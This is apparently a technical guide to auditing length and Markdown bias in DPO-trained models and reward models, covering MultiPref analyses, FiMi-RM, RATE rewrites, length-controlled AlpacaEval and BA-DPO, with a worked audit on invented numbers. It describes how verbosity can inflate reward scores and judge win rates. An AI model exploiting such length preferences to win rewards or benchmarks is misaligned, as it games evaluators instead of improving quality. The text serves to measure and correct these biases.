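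Measuring a preference for length requires a threshold, because the answers in almost every pair differ slightly in length. In its analysis of MultiPref, which has 30,847 judgments from 227 annotators, *BA-DPO* counts an answer as longer only if it has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. Of the judgments, 58.7% meet this threshold. The longer answer won 73% of those, so its log-odds of winning are $\log(0.73/0.27) = 0.99$. Thresholds between 1.25 and 3 give similar log-odds, from 0.91 to 1.05. In 26.4% of all judgments, some of which also meet the length threshold, only one answer had Markdown, and it won with log-odds of 0.98.

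Since longer answers often have more markup, the developer should also check how often Markdown wins among pairs of similar length.

### Splitting accuracy by length

A reward model's overall accuracy can hide a length preference. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) split a test set of human preferences into pairs whose chosen answer was longer (58% of the total) and pairs whose rejected answer was longer. They compared an ordinary reward model with three corrected ones. The first subtracts a penalty for each token. The second, ODIN, has separate outputs for length and quality. The third, their own FiMi-RM, trains a small network to predict the reward from length alone, then trains the reward model so that its rewards are uncorrelated with that prediction.

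| Reward model | Qwen2.5 7B, chosen longer | Qwen2.5 7B, rejected longer | Gemma 2 9B, chosen longer | Gemma 2 9B, rejected longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 79.4% | 51.8% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 76.8% | 56.7% |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

Overall accuracy for the Qwen models ranges only from 69.8% to 70.5%. A model that always favored the longer answer would score 100% on pairs where the longer answer is preferred, 0% on pairs where the shorter one is, and 58% overall.

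Equal accuracy on both halves isn't necessarily the right target. Suppose quality is unrelated to length, but raters add a bonus of 1 to the longer answer's score. If the true quality gap is always 1, in either direction, a model that judged quality perfectly would agree with 64% of the labels where the longer answer won and 81% of those where the shorter one did. The shorter answer has to be clearly better to overcome the bonus, so the labels favoring it are more reliable. A model with equal accuracy would still have part of the raters' bias. If longer answers really are better on average, a perfect model can instead agree more often with the labels where the longer answer won.

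The relation between length and reward may also be curved. FiMi-RM's fitted curve rises almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattens and sometimes dips. A single correlation coefficient would not show this shape, so the audit should plot average reward by length bin.

For a DPO model, the developer can run the same test with the implicit reward on held-out pairs. *BA-DPO* uses a related measure, the held-out gap, which is accuracy on pairs that differ in a feature minus accuracy on pairs that don't. In one set of runs on MultiPref, a small DPO model agreed with 64.0% of labels when lengths differed and 52.1% when they were similar, so its score mostly predicted the raters' preference for length.

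### Scoring matched answers

Matched answers test a feature directly, but a rewrite that should change one feature often changes others. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) show this with film reviews. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite each of those reviews to begin with a consonant. GPT-4o also fixed the typos, and one review's reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Comparing only the two rewards would make it look as if the reward model dislikes opening vowels.

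The solution is to rewrite the review twice. GPT-4o rewrote the changed review to begin with a vowel again, and the reward stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero, because neither has typos. The method assumes that unintended changes are equally likely in both directions and add a fixed amount to the reward. It costs only about $60 for 25,000 reviews.

With real reward models, comparing long answers with short ones gave a much larger length effect than the double rewrite did. Reber and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent length bias may come from other differences between the answers. They also found that OffsetBias, the retrained version of FsfairX, reduced length bias less than the simple comparison suggested.

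Automatic checks can remove bad rewrites. *DynaCF* (2026) discards a rewrite that shares too few tokens with the original. Its limits are stricter for math and code, where the rewrite must also keep every number. When editing for length, it shortens only redundant text.

An auditor should score each answer in a matched pair by both the sum and the average of the DPO model's per-token log-ratios. If only the sum favors padded answers, the preference depends on the number of tokens. Tests for language preference should use carefully translated pairs. The log-ratio removes any preference that the reference model already had.

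People should also judge some of the matched pairs, to set the target rate. Before the retraining by Bharadwaj and colleagues, described earlier, the reward models' preference for structure matched people's. The retraining overshot, and the models' disagreement with people on structure rose from 12.6% to 17.3%.

### Retraining on the same pairs

The first three steps can show that a model has a preference, but finding the cause requires retraining. To test whether the scoring method is a cause, the developer keeps the pairs, labels and starting model fixed and switches, for example, from summed to averaged log-ratios. The constant $\beta$ then needs retuning. The runs should end at a similar KL divergence from the reference model, because a model that has hardly changed will seem less biased. Repeating the runs with several random seeds shows how much of the difference is noise.

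To test the labels, the developer changes them and keeps the score fixed. Zhao and colleagues had each reward model relabel the same 8,000 pairs, then trained on each set of labels with identical DPO settings. Replacing the ordinary reward model with FiMi-RM shortened the Qwen model's answers from 254 to 174 tokens and the Gemma model's from 267 to 189. Similarly, *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports that a model trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer than one trained on labels from a rule based on model size.

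Without a second labeller, the developer can balance the data by keeping equal numbers of pairs in which the longer answer won and pairs in which the shorter answer won, matched by the size of the length gap. As another control, the developer can train on randomly labelled pairs. If the same preference appears after several random relabellings, it can't come from the labels.

### Comparing outputs in tokens and characters

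One model's answers can be longer than another's in tokens but shorter in characters. When Zhao and colleagues used their Gemma reward models to pick the best of eight answers, the length-penalty model's choices averaged 712 characters and 158 tokens, while ODIN's averaged 684 characters and 168 tokens. A change in characters per token can mean that a model is using more markup, more code or another language, so the developer should check for each of these.

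Markdown rates should be corrected for length, because a shorter answer has less room for lists. *BA-DPO* sorts answers into five length groups and weights the groups to match the reference model's outputs.

The outputs matter even if a corrected model passes every test on existing answers. Lamparth showed that such tests can miss a bias that has shifted to another feature.

### Length bias in model judges

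Longer outputs could simply be better, but developers usually ask another model to judge this, and judges have their own length bias. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) argues that judges mostly reward information, which tends to increase with length. Asking GPT-4 for detail raised its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 65.8%, and asking for brevity lowered it to 16.0%. Pasting the same answer three times lowered the win rate, so extra length alone didn't help. That padding is easy to spot, though, and the judge was less reliable in subtler cases. For a question about whether a tweet was offensive, it preferred a rambling answer of over 500 words to a shorter one that people chose.

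The usual correction comes from Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. AlpacaEval compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(\text{model preferred}) = \sigma\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\frac{\Delta n}{s} + \psi\,\gamma_x\right).$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's general strength relative to the baseline, $\Delta n$ is the difference in length, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$. The coefficients $\phi$ and $\psi$ are fitted for each model. Because the tanh function levels off, increasing an already large length difference has little effect. Setting $\Delta n$ to zero and averaging over the instructions gives the length-controlled win rate. For example, if $\theta$ is 0.2, the length term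 is 0.6 and the difficulty term is zero, removing the length term lowers the predicted win rate from 69% to 55%.

The correction made the benchmark harder to game. When GPT-4 Turbo was asked to be concise or detailed, its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its length-controlled rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The benchmark's rank correlation with human votes in Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the p-value for the improvement was 0.07.

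The regression also has weaknesses. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only good answers about as long as the baseline's. The regression attributed the losses to length and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting the size of $\phi$ reduced this to 12.2%. They tested the method only on fairly simple English instructions, and it corrects only for length.

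Hu and colleagues compared the corrected rates with human votes. They also built AdapAlpaca, which compares each answer with a reference of similar length.

| GPT-4's prompt | People, usual reference | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | People, matched reference | Judge, matched reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
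| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

The length-controlled rate does better than the paper suggests. The paper calls it unreliable because it differs from people's votes by up to 24 points, but those votes compared answers of unequal length, while the rate estimates the result at equal length. Compared with votes on matched references, its errors are 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points, and it clearly undervalues the last prompt.

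Three Tulu 2 models kept most of their improvement from DPO when response lengths were matched. DPO raised their win rates by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points on AlpacaEval, and by 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points on AdapAlpaca, which matches lengths.

Strict length matching leaves few examples. *reWordBench* (2025) compared only answers whose lengths were within three tokens of each other, which left 100 to 250 pairs per test. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) allows a length difference of up to 25% in characters and also applies a logistic adjustment. For one pair of Gemini models, the two methods gave different results for which model a judge preferred. In another comparison, a judge's preferred model changed in 4 of 10 repeated runs. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) keeps the answers fixed and repeats the evaluation with a second judge, which is a sensible check for any audit.

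An audit should report raw win rates, length-controlled win rates, and output length. The length-controlled rate alone can't reveal a length preference because it is designed to remove the effect of one.

### BA-DPO's correction for annotator bias

BA-DPO (Bias-Adjusted DPO) estimates label bias during training. The developer names a feature that software can detect, and $\delta$ is 1 for an answer that has it and 0 otherwise. Each annotator $k$ has a bias $\theta_k$ toward the feature, which the loss adds to the DPO margin $m$:

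$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(m + \theta_k(\delta_w - \delta_l)\big).$$

Training learns the biases together with the policy, and the developer discards them afterwards. A simpler, pooled version learns one bias for all annotators.

For example, longer answers won 73% of the pairs in the MultiPref length figures. At the start of training, when every margin is zero, a bias of 0.99 gives a pair a weight of 0.27 if the longer answer won and 0.73 if the shorter one did. Both groups therefore have the same total weight (0.73 × 0.27). Like R-DPO, BA-DPO gives more weight to wins by shorter answers, but it learns the size of the correction from the labels. It doesn't change DPO's sum over tokens.

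The researchers first tested it on a bias they had planted. They signed answers from UltraFeedback with names typical of women or men and of Black or white Americans, then simulated 60 annotators who on average favored women's names and Black names. The table shows the probability that a trained model assigns to each group of names when it signs an answer.

| Method | Qwen2.5 0.5B, women's names | Qwen2.5 0.5B, Black names | Llama 3.1 8B, women's names | Llama 3.1 8B, Black names |
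|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.498 | 0.517 | 0.465 | 0.521 |
| DPO | 0.964 | 0.991 | 0.967 | 0.986 |
| BA-DPO, pooled | 0.549 | 0.608 | 0.492 | 0.555 |

BA-DPO removed 81 to 95% of DPO's shift. The test favors the method because the simulated votes follow exactly the formula that BA-DPO assumes. The developer also has to declare every biased feature. When the researchers declared only the gender of the names, BA-DPO removed 28% of the gender shift and almost none of the shift toward Black names.

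The bias planted in the labels can explain the shift toward women's names without a scoring artifact. Women's and men's names have almost the same number of tokens, and the planted bias averaged about 1 in log-odds. With $\beta$ at 0.1, DPO's ideal policy would multiply the odds of a woman's name by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so even 0.96 is less than the labels imply.

Tokenization distorted the measurement when the researchers sampled signatures instead of reading probabilities. The small reference model gave Black names a probability of 0.52, yet 79% of its sampled signatures used a Black name. Many of these names share a first token, such as "La" or "De", so their probabilities add up at the first step. The sampling method keeps only the most probable tokens, so it dropped many of the white names, which are mostly single tokens. An audit based on samples would have found a strong bias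 before preference training began.

### Length and Markdown on MultiPref

With real annotators, BA-DPO removed about half of the length that DPO added. The table shows average output length and the held-out gap.

| Method | Qwen2.5 0.5B, tokens | Gap | Llama 3.1 8B, tokens | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 0.126 | 378 | 0.095 |
| BA-DPO, pooled | 341 | 0.019 | 344 | 0.034 |
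| R-DPO | 311 | −0.040 | 317 | −0.038 |
| SamPO | 421 | 0.088 | 383 | 0.061 |

With a penalty of 0.005 per token, R-DPO shortened answers the most, but its negative gap suggests that it overcorrected and made the score favor shorter answers. At the published penalty of 0.02, the small model's answers fell to 138 tokens, and its Markdown rate rose to 70%, compared with 62% under DPO.

These results suggest that the labels are a major cause of the extra length on MultiPref. BA-DPO, which corrects for the labels but keeps the sum, gave shorter answers than DPO. SamPO evens out the sums without correcting for the labels, and its answers were longer. However, BA-DPO leaves half of the increase unexplained. Some of that half may reflect useful content, and some may come from pairs below the 1.5 threshold, which the correction ignores.

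The small gap under BA-DPO also needs careful interpretation. In the earlier set of runs, the small model's accuracy fell to 52.6% on pairs with different lengths and was 51.6% on the rest. The gap closed because the model could no longer use length to predict the labels, and its score reflected little else that could predict them.

Annotators favored Markdown about as strongly as length, but DPO raised the small model's Markdown rate only from 58.3% to 61.8%, which was within the noise between runs. The held-out gap of 0.066 still indicated a preference. BA-DPO reduced that gap to 0.004, and reduced the larger model's gap from 0.067 to 0.033. DPO may have amplified length more because more than twice as many judgments differed in length as in Markdown. A scoring artifact tied to length could also have contributed, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

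### Why labels can't prove bias

*BA-DPO* also proves a limit on what any analysis of the labels can show. Suppose two annotators compare answers that are equally good apart from length. Anna chooses the longer one 82% of the time and Ben 62%, which are log-odds of 1.5 and 0.5. At least two explanations fit:

| | Value of length | Anna's bias | Ben's bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length is worthless | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
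| Length is valuable | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Both explanations predict exactly the same votes, because only the sum of value and bias affects a choice, so more votes wouldn't help distinguish them. We can infer from the labels that Anna's bias is 1.0 higher than Ben's, and the theorem extends this to differences in bias within any group of annotators linked by shared comparisons. But we can't tell from the labels whether the feature is valuable or every annotator is biased toward it.

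BA-DPO therefore needs an assumption from outside the data. By default, it treats the shared preference as bias and keeps the feature about as common as in the reference model. Developers can instead set a target, such as equal rates for women's and men's names. Setting this target lowered the small DPO model's probabilities from 0.96 and 0.99 to 0.50 and 0.47 without new labels. Length has no obvious fair target, so developers need other evidence, such as careful human ratings of matched answers.

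### Labels or score?

More than one of these results can hold at once, because a scoring artifact can add to a label bias.

| Result | Likely source |
|---|---|
| Balancing the labels reduces the preference while the score stays fixed | Labels |
| A separate reward model trained on the same pairs has the same preference | Labels |
| Changing from sums to averages reduces the preference while the labels stay fixed | Score |
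| The preference for the same text changes with the tokenizer | Score |
| The preference appears after several random relabellings | Score, or another part of the training setup |
| The reference model already has the preference | Earlier training |

### A worked audit

All the numbers in this example are invented. A team trains a model with DPO on 20,000 English preference pairs. The trained model's answers average 420 tokens, compared with 300 for the reference model.

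In half of the pairs, one answer is at least 1.5 times as long as the other, and the longer one wins 60% of the time. When only one answer has Markdown, it wins 51% of the time, so the team focuses on length. On held-out pairs with different lengths, the implicit reward agrees with 78% of the labels where the longer answer won and 45% where the shorter one did. It therefore ranks the longer answer higher in 0.6 × 78% + 0.4 × 55% = 69% of these pairs, compared with 60% for the raters.

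Next, the team pads 300 answers with redundant sentences. People prefer the padded version 30% of the time. The model gives it the higher summed score in 66% of cases and the higher averaged score in 48%, so the number of terms in the sum seems to matter.

The team then retrains with each score on each of two sets of labels, using three seeds per combination. In the balanced set, longer and shorter answers win equally often. The team removes random pairs from the original set so that both sets are the same size. The table shows average output length, which varies by about 8 tokens between seeds.

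| Score | Original labels | Balanced labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summed log-ratio | 420 tokens | 380 tokens |
| Averaged log-ratio | 345 tokens | 310 tokens |

Most of the extra length is a scoring artifact, since averaging removes 70 to 75 of the 120 extra tokens. A smaller part comes from the labels, and balancing them removes 35 to 40. All four models average 4.2 characters per token, so a change in language or markup doesn't explain the difference.

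The team can't tell from the labels whether that smaller part is a bias, so it asks people to compare 400 pairs of new answers. The raters like the averaged model's answers about as much as the summed model's. Between the two averaged models, they prefer the one trained on the original labels 57% of the time. These raters disliked padding in the earlier test, so the extra 35 tokens probably contain something useful. The team switches to averaged log-ratios and keeps the original labels.
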